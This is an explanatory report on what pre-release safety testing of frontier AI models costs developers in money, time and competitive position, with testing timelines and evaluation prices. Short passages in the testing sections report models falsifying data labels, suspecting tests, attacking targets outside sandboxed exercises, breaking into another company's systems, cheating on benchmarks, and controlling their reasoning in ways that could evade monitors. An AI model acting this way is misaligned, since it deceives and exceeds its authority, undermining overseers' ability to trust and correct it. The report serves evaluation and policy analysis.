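# What pre-release safety measures cost AI developers in money, time and competitive position

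## What do developers do before release, and what kinds of cost does it carry?

Pre-deployment safety measures are the steps an artificial intelligence (AI) company takes to find and reduce serious risks before it makes a model public. The company tests what the model can do, builds protections against misuse, monitors the model during training and decides whether to release it. Most of this work concerns three grave risks: that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, helps someone break into critical computer networks, or acts outside the authority its operators gave it. The companies most involved are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train some of the world's most capable AI models.

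Each of these measures costs developers money, time or competitive position. People disagree sharply about how much, partly because they lump together costs that arise at different stages before a model's release.

### One model's route to release

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into a usable assistant, often through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model for doing tasks well. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety record for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists such checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers want that version because refusals to answer dangerous questions would hide most of what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

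While training runs, a second team prepares the dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model could give real help with a catastrophic act. Most frontier developers keep this team apart from the one that builds the model. Its members begin with threat modelling: together with outside specialists they work out how a disaster might happen, step by step, and which steps a model could make easier. The tests themselves vary enormously in effort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association, describes three common types:

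- A relative assessment compares the new model's scores on automated question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker across the board, testing can stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for one particular skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as the ability to carry out laboratory work.
- A threat simulation rehearses a long stretch of the dangerous task with harmless stand-ins. It often takes the form of an uplift study, a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it, so that researchers can measure the difference.

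Automated comparisons take days. The Forum describes threat simulations as "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. The end result is a set of scores and a written judgement about what they mean.

Red-teaming overlaps with all this. Specialists or programs try to make the model or its protections fail, then give engineers a list of failures to fix. Red-teaming examines problems in more depth than an automated test but covers fewer cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that its red-teamers usually try each scenario only once because of the human effort involved.

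Engineers then build safeguards, measures to stop people from using a capable model to do harm. They can train the model to refuse, restrict who may use it, or add a classifier, a smaller program that scans requests and answers and flags those that look harmful. Anthropic used all of these in September 2026. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic put stricter filters on Fable, which anyone can use, and reserved direct access to Mythos for people and organisations it had vetted.

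Outside testers, such as government institutes or independent organisations, also get access to models before release. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself and gave external evaluators several versions of the model, only some of them trained against harmful behaviour. The evaluators' findings informed its launch decision. An outside team can check a company's claims without having a stake in the result, and it may catch problems the company missed. It does not certify that a model is safe, however, and the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for that.

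The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders may release the model, release it with restrictions, or send it back for more work.

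Developers do not follow this sequence strictly, and they are following it less over time. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that danger can begin before release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it can misbehave during training. METR proposed testing earlier and adding security and monitoring inside the company. Developers have since moved in that direction, which affects cost because safety work during training can delay the training itself.

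### How a test result becomes a requirement

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for deciding, from test results, which safeguards to apply or whether to halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had one. Nine of the twelve frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

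OpenAI's version has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

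OpenAI applied the rule in August 2026, when it concluded after a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed: isolated testing environments, tighter protection of the model's files, monitoring of every task in which Astra acted as an agent, and a pause in all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

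The trigger was a failure to rule out that Astra was above the threshold; no one had yet shown that it was. This approach is deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, automated tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it is above one, and the company has erred on the side of caution in doubtful cases. Saving money on tests can therefore be expensive, because a developer with only crude tests will often be unable to rule out danger and will then have to pay for safeguards that a better test might have shown to be unnecessary.

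A developer saves money in the same way when a model's result falls below the next threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore gave Fable 5.1 the biological safeguards it had already built for Fable 5.

### Five kinds of cost

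Developers pay salaries for testers and security engineers, fees for biologists, and for laboratory space for uplift studies. They also need computing power to run evaluations, and to run classifiers and monitors for as long as the model is in service. Engineers express this as compute overhead, the extra computing power a measure uses as a percentage of the computing power used by the system it protects.

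Developers lose calendar time when safety work delays a release. Safeguards can also make a model less useful to customers, mostly through false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 would go on blocking some benign uses. Developers can also lose market position when customers, investors or researchers go to a rival because the rival's model came out sooner or refused less. This loss is the hardest to measure.

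The safety tax is the total a developer gives up, across all five, by making a model safer. Older papers call part of it the "alignment tax".

These costs also differ in how often they recur. Writing a test or designing a classifier is a one-off cost, which later models can share. Running the test is a cost per model. Filtering every answer is a cost per use, and it grows with the number of customers. Put together, and with everything converted into money, the tax over a family of models is

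*T* = *F* + *M* × *R* + *Q* × (*c* + *h* × *v*) + *D* × *w*

The values in this table are invented, purely to show how the sum behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Safety tax, in total | to be worked out |
| *F* | One-off cost of building tests, safeguards and monitors | $6 million |
| *M* | Number of models | 3 |
| *R* | Cost of testing and monitoring one model before release, in staff, fees and computing power | $2 million |
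| *Q* | Number of requests from users | 1 billion |
| *c* | Computing cost of filtering one request | $0.002 |
| *h* | Share of requests that end in a false refusal | 1 in 1,000 |
| *v* | Value lost with each false refusal, including customers who leave | $1 |
| *D* | Days by which safety work postpones releases, over all the models | 5 |
| *w* | Cost of one day's delay, in lost sales and lost market position | $4 million |

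In millions of dollars, the total *T* is 35, made up of 6 for building, 6 for running (3 × 2), 3 for use (1,000 × 0.003) and 20 for delay (5 × 4). Without the five-day delay, it would be 15. With the delay and ten times as many requests, the cost of use would rise from 3 to 30 and the total to 62, even with no additional testing. Releasing a fourth model would add only 2 if it caused no further delay or traffic.

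A finance department can find *F*, *R* and *c* in its own accounts, but it has to guess at *v* and *w*. In this example, the guess about *w* accounts for more than half of the total.

### The critical path

*D* depends less on the amount of safety work than on where that work falls in the schedule. In any project some tasks have to wait for others, and the longest chain of such tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible finishing date. Work outside the critical path costs money but causes no delay.

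Suppose, again with invented figures, that training takes 120 days. From day 40 to day 100, a safety team writes its tests, tries them on checkpoints and builds a classifier. These two months of work don't delay the launch, because the model would not have been ready any sooner without them. On day 120 training ends, and the team needs three days to test the finished model. If everything else is ready, the testing delays the launch by three days, along with all sales and customers' projects. If the company needs until day 125 to prepare its servers anyway, the testing does not delay the launch.

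Developers cannot do all of their testing on earlier checkpoints, because these differ from the model that customers will get. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet had its later training. If the finished model gets a bad result, release has to wait while the developer builds or strengthens a safeguard, which takes much longer than testing.

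One way to avoid this is to build safeguards in advance that would suffice for any plausible test result, then finish the detailed tests alongside a limited release. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may choose to do this. Safeguards built for the worst case block more harmless requests, so this approach reduces *D* but increases *h*. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Fable 5.1, launching it with a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and continuing to improve the classifiers afterwards.

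A single pause can delay some model releases without delaying others. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the company still expected to release a new model soon, but that the pause would affect later releases, Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. More safety work may hold up development in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then have to wait for any documentation that was unfinished when it was due to continue.

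### Cheap insurance or a handicap

One side of the dispute calls these measures cheap insurance. It mostly counts the cost of building and running tests, *F* and *R*, and compares that with the size of the accident they might prevent. OpenAI's governance framework classes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage as severe. The hypothetical tax of $35 million would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a $1 billion accident by 3.5 percentage points. Without the cost of delay, a reduction of 1.5 points would be enough.

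Others argue that the measures handicap developers in a race, mainly through delay, stalled research and customers lost to rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing its research environments "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It puts the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, not of all the computing power the company uses. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company also said its pause hurt it competitively.

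Both sets of figures can be true, since a test that costs little to run may still delay a valuable product. The figures also count different people's costs. The developer pays the full cost of a safety measure, but much of the loss from a stolen or misused model would fall on the public, so a measure can be worth the money for society even if the company that adopts it doesn't recoup the expense.

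The effect of a pause also depends on what rivals do. If every frontier developer stopped for the same five days, each would lose some sales but would barely fall behind the others, and *w* would shrink. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows for the opposite case, in which a rival releases first. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

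## How long does testing take, and how long do testers get?

Disputes about safety testing often focus on a single number of days, which can measure any of three things. Access is how long a tester can use a model before its release. Active work is how long the tester spends running tests and interpreting the results. Delay is how many days the developer postpones the release for testing. A tester might have access to a model for a month and work on it for three weeks without delaying the release.

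The testing dates for OpenAI's GPT-5 are unusually clear. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and put the length of its evaluation at three weeks. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so METR had up to four weeks of access. These dates don't show how much the testing delayed the release, because it is unknown when OpenAI would have launched without METR.

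### The report that testing fell from months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and the groups assessing its models had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. At the time, OpenAI was about to release its o3 model.

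City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more careful as its models improved. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that other sources blamed the shorter testing time on OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

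There were also complaints about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised specialised tests in which it would give a model extra training on, for instance, biological data, to see how dangerous a determined misuser could make it. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a somewhat different model.

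### What the documents record

System cards and testers' own reports give a more mixed picture. Most of the entries below come from a list that miclchen compiled with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on it. miclchen then made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to check the original documents. METR's own text confirms the four weeks for GPT-5, but the other entries from the list are provisional.

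The entries for September 2026 have other sources. Two come from the developers' own documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The last comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

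| Release | Model | Tester | Period before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Outside experts and others | About 6 months of testing; OpenAI began recruiting experts about 7 months before launch | City AM; miclchen |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from start and launch dates | miclchen |
| September 2024 | o1-mini and o1-preview | METR | 12 days with o1-mini, 6 with o1-preview | miclchen |
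| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days of access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days of work (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of work | METR; miclchen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release, less than a week to evaluate | miclchen |
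| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks of work | miclchen |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing | miclchen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days of testing, on two checkpoints | miclchen |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days of testing, 2 of them with high-throughput access | OpenAI |
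| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days of access | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None | Ticong |

The table includes only tests whose length was disclosed, so its figures may not be typical of the industry. METR (2026), for example, describes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail but does not give its length.

The o3 entry gives METR three weeks with the model, while the Financial Times reported that other testers had only days. Both accounts can be true. The newspaper's sources came from several groups, including OpenAI's own staff, and we can't infer from METR's access how long the others had. Testing time can also differ between models, as in the o1 release, where METR had twice as long with one model as with the other. A group that tested only a late version of o3 could have had a few days with it after METR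 had already spent weeks on an earlier one. OpenAI puts METR's testing time at fifteen days rather than three weeks, but it may simply have counted working days. METR was dissatisfied with the time it had, writing that it had done the work "over only three weeks".

The usual comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates how much time each tester lost. It sets six months, the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme, against the time a single group had to test o3. GPT-4's system card does not state how long any one expert could use the model. Some of the fall is probably real, since red-teamers began work on GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch and no later entry in the table comes close to that.

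Testing periods have not fallen steadily since the autumn of 2024. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from between 6 and 12 days for o1 to three weeks for GPT-5, then dropped to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, and it had none with Mythos 5.1, for reasons Ticong could not establish. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5. Weeks before Mythos 5.1 was released, it reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. The institute may still test Mythos 5.1, but its findings would come too late for Anthropic to fix a safeguard before release.

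### How much time the tests need

The AI Security Institute published planning figures for its own testing before February 2025. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some manual effort, such as examining individual failures and devising new attacks, take one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, can take several weeks. The institute uses the slower methods when the faster ones find something worrying, so these times add up in the cases that matter most. A team with three working days can run its automated tests but has no time to investigate surprising results.

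Some tests have grown longer since then because models now work alone for many hours. For Astra, OpenAI had experts supervise the model as it tried to break into a widely used web browser, without giving it any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The two stages took 41 hours for one target, not counting the time needed to write up the result. A tester with enough computing power can run many such tests at once but can't make any of them finish sooner.

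miclchen quotes two documents from 2025 that give a figure for adequate testing time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for evaluations, calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

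Among the individual testers in the table, only METR had 20 business days (four calendar weeks), and only with GPT-5. Its access began on 10 July, exactly 20 business days before the launch, although its active work fell about a week short of that. METR had half the 20-day norm with Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the norm. Shorter access may be justified, since both documents allow exceptions and a small update to a familiar model may need less testing than a new one. But several of these models were their developers' most capable at the time.

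A 20-day testing norm can delay a launch by much less than 20 days if testing starts before training ends. In the invented schedule from the previous section, training ends on day 120 and the servers are ready on day 125. If outside testers get four weeks from the end of training, they finish on day 148 and the launch is 23 days late. If they start on day 100 with a checkpoint, they finish on day 128 and the launch is three days late. At the invented price of $4 million a day, starting early cuts the cost of delay from $92 million to $12 million. However, the testers then spend most of their time on a model that is still changing.

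### What happened when testers ran short

Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a test that could not be done in the time available. Apollo, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. By Apollo's own account, it had less time for testing than these dates suggest, but Anthropic's system card gives no exact figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test the same model, and the UK institute had three working days.

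According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model because it decided that it needed further experiments and expected them to take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic went ahead with the release, so any count of the model's outside testers that includes Apollo includes one whose evaluation produced no result.

Apollo lacked time to design new experiments, and a few more days to run its existing ones would not have solved that. Testers can do some of this design work between releases, but they often learn what experiments a new model requires only after trying it. Short notice makes the problem worse. Four months earlier, Anthropic had described its arrangement with outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

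In September 2026, Apollo reported results after only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which it put into six test environments. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo concluded that with so much suspicion and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

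Those 17 runs also illustrate why the number of requests a tester can send matters as much as the number of days. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Apollo found that Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs (*p* = 0.0017). At that rate, 100 runs would have had only a 16% chance of showing any falsified labels, so Apollo would most likely have reported that Astra never falsified anything. The chance rises to 82% with 1,000 runs and reaches 95% at about 1,760. Apollo could do 10,000 runs because OpenAI gave it high-throughput access for two of its three days.

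Many testers do not get that. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and the developer capped the number of requests, so they soon hit the cap and could not finish large or thorough evaluations before the launch. The article gives no figures for particular models, so it is weak evidence about how far testing periods have fallen. It is more useful for showing that a week of access through a shared, capped connection may allow much less than a week's worth of testing.

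Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios, which makes it hard for them to insist on better terms.

The UK institute also left some of its work on Astra unfinished. It measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra could handle problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to monitor the model by reading its reasoning. But the institute did not finish testing whether Astra could use such abilities to slip past monitors while working as an agent. OpenAI's card gives no reason, but the institute noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

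Testers who are short of time can rely on the developer's own evidence. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran three sets of its own tasks during its 10 business days of access. METR reached the broad conclusion that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it called the assessment preliminary. An assessment based mostly on a company's data is also a weaker check on that company than one based on independent tests.

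### Do automation and earlier checkpoints make up for short windows?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient by automating much of it, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. If that is right, a few days of testing at the end can be enough, because most of the work is automated or was already done on the checkpoints.

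Automation shortens testing considerably. For one measured part of its automated red-teaming of Astra, OpenAI used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or a little over eight days on 1,000 such chips. No team of people could try as many attacks in that time. OpenAI could also replay old jailbreaks, the tricks that had got past earlier models' safeguards, and quickly check that they no longer worked. Outside firms benefit from automation too. Trajectory Labs, a contractor for Anthropic, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours of red-teaming. It found no universal jailbreak, though in four sessions it obtained a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model.

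Testers find common problems quickly with tests of this kind. The UK institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a simulated open-source project. A tester with a few hundred runs would almost certainly notice behaviour that frequent.

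When models cheat, automated scores are harder to trust and human judgement becomes the bottleneck. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend instead.

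OpenAI ran into similar trouble with Astra. In one cybersecurity test, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. In a biology test, some checkpoints used the name of a setting, which contained "single_true", to infer how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI learned of this by analysing what the models had written during the test, which it has since decided to retire. Such checks take time, and some errors surface only after launch. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the system card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. The same kind of mistake could occur in a test for catastrophic risks, though this benchmark was not one. The UK institute had warned in its early guidance against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

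How well a checkpoint can stand in for the finished model depends on what is being tested. A near-final checkpoint may well match the finished model's knowledge of virology, but other traits can change late in training. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its own written reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor, rose particularly during reinforcement learning. Testers who examined only an early checkpoint would have underestimated it. OpenAI also built several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so no one could have run them on checkpoints during training. It built them partly in response to an incident in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a safety test.

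Months of ordinary use inside a company also reveal odd and rare behaviour that testers didn't think to look for. Anthropic considered its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5's, because its staff had used the newer model less. A developer that releases a model sooner after finishing it gives up some of this evidence, however good its automated tests are.

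OpenAI's defence is therefore strongest for familiar dangers that a program can test thousands of times and grade reliably. It is much weaker for rare behaviour, for new abilities that need new tests, and for models that suspect they are being tested. Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 and Astra fell into the second group. These difficulties matter more as models improve, so a testing period long enough for one model may be too short for its successor, even if the tests run faster.

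More time before release would not solve every problem. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad habits fairly easy to see, which it took as a mildly reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice worse ones. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who agreed with METR's earlier point that models can do harm before release. He concluded that release is no longer the important barrier. Some evaluators now want outside testing during training, which would also give them more time to develop experiments.

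## What does testing for dangerous abilities cost in money?

Longer testing also costs more money, and how much more depends on the kind of test. A developer can test a model on a set of written questions for less than $100, while one laboratory study with human volunteers cost $1.9 million.

### Question sets

In a question set, the model gives one written answer to each question and a program marks it. The price of a run depends on the number of questions, the length of the answers and how much the developer charges per token (a fragment of text). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of test prices from the EvalEval Coalition, gives a price of $85 to $10,926 per commercial model for HELM, a large collection of general tests from 2022. Researchers have since found ways to shorten such tests. One group used 100 questions from a 14,000-question set to estimate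 scores on the full set to within about 2%.

Question sets that test for dangerous abilities cost far more to build than to run, because specialists have to write and check the questions. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology set, cost $2.9 million. The virology test has 322 questions, many with original laboratory photographs (Frontier Model Forum, *Latest from the FMF*), so METR's estimate works out to about $1,240 per question.

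The tests developers pay for are useful only for a short time. A low score on the virology test helps to rule out danger, but OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it in early 2025. Models now beat experts on most such question sets, often within months, so testers have to pay for harder ones or switch to other kinds of test.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model works through many steps, such as reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes, and the tester pays for every step. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 a run, but costs vary widely. One pass through GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, cost as much as $2,829. One pass through PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about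 $9,500, including $1,320 for a second model to grade the work.

Testing costs vary partly with the choice of model, since some developers charge over 100 times as much per token as others. They also vary with the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, costs for identical tasks differed 33-fold. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On one web-browsing benchmark, a set-up costing $1,577 completed 40% of tasks, while another costing $171 completed 42%.

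Longer tasks cost more to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the one-minute task would cost under a cent, the hour-long task a few dollars and the week-long task thousands of dollars.

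Testers can save money by capping the tokens a model can use per task, but they may then miss a dangerous ability. When AISI raised its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The benchmarks in the EvalEval survey measure general usefulness, and none tests for catastrophic risk. Token prices, scaffolds and task length affect the cost of safety tests in the same way, but the survey's dollar amounts are probably too low for such tests. A safety tester wants to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, which requires bigger token budgets, several scaffolds, isolated computers, and specialists to read what the model did. However, a developer testing its own model pays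 only for the computing, without the profit margin in the public price.

Developers are also running out of cheap agent tasks that are hard enough to be useful. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, describes three test suites of increasing realism in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 20 of the 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once, so testers would learn little from giving them to a stronger successor. In the most realistic suite, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest. Testers can still learn from that suite, but each attempt takes longer.

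### Why testers pay for the same task many times

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task, and the bill is the number of tasks times the number of repeats times the price of a run. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the typical error in an estimate from *n* independent runs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model solves a task half the time, eight runs measure its success rate with a typical error of 18 percentage points. Halving that error to 9 points takes 32 runs, which quadruples the cost. With eight repeats, the $40,000 leaderboard would cost $320,000 and a PaperBench evaluation more than $75,000. Repeats can also change the conclusion about an agent's ability. On a customer-service benchmark, one agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

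Safety testers also care about rare successes, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in one of every 100 attempts on average, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At PaperBench's price of about $475 per paper, 300 attempts would cost about $142,500.

Many published comparisons of agents use too few runs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 pairs of agents across seven benchmarks, each pairing a cheaper agent with a more expensive one that appeared more accurate. In 27 pairs, there was too little data to tell whether the more expensive agent was better. The paper also found a cheaper way to choose among agents: try all of them briefly, drop the weakest and spend the remaining money testing the rest. On a software-engineering benchmark, this cost 6.6% as much as testing every agent in full.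 Safety testers could use this method to pick a scaffold.

Testers can also stop repeating a task once their estimate of the model's performance is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that a tool that does this automatically saved 57% to 97% of planned runs. AISI tried the tool on public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and writing, where repeats are plentiful. The tool needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so it will save least when testers are looking for rare but dangerous successes.

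### Simulated networks and unpublished flaws

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from the first break-in to the final goal. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, its hardest range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had none.

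Running the test was cheap by comparison. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, broke into the network in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168. At that price, 12 runs cost about $2,000. The older GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long, at a median cost of $429. A better model can therefore be cheaper to test on a given range, although it also makes the range obsolete sooner. Both models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, though AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

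Using real software flaws can make a cyber test even harder, but they are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular benchmark with serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before the test was first run. The flaws also stop being useful for testing once they become public, because later models may learn about them in training.

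One frontier developer suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. This would save the tester money but expose the owners of real systems to an attack by the model.

### Expert red-teaming

The cost of human red-teaming depends on the number of specialists, their hours and their hourly rates, which companies seldom publish. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Claude Fable 5.1 would cost about $15,000 if one person worked at a time. At the same rate, a team of 20 specialists working for two weeks would cost $320,000. The true rate may be higher because few people understand both weapons and AI models.

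With automated red-teaming, developers pay for computing instead of wages. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. The EvalEval survey prices a weaker chip at $1.50 an hour and a stronger one at $2.50, which suggests the attacks cost $300,000 to $500,000. The middle of that range, $400,000, would pay for 2,000 hours of a specialist's time at the assumed rate of $200 an hour, or about one person for a year.

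### Uplift studies

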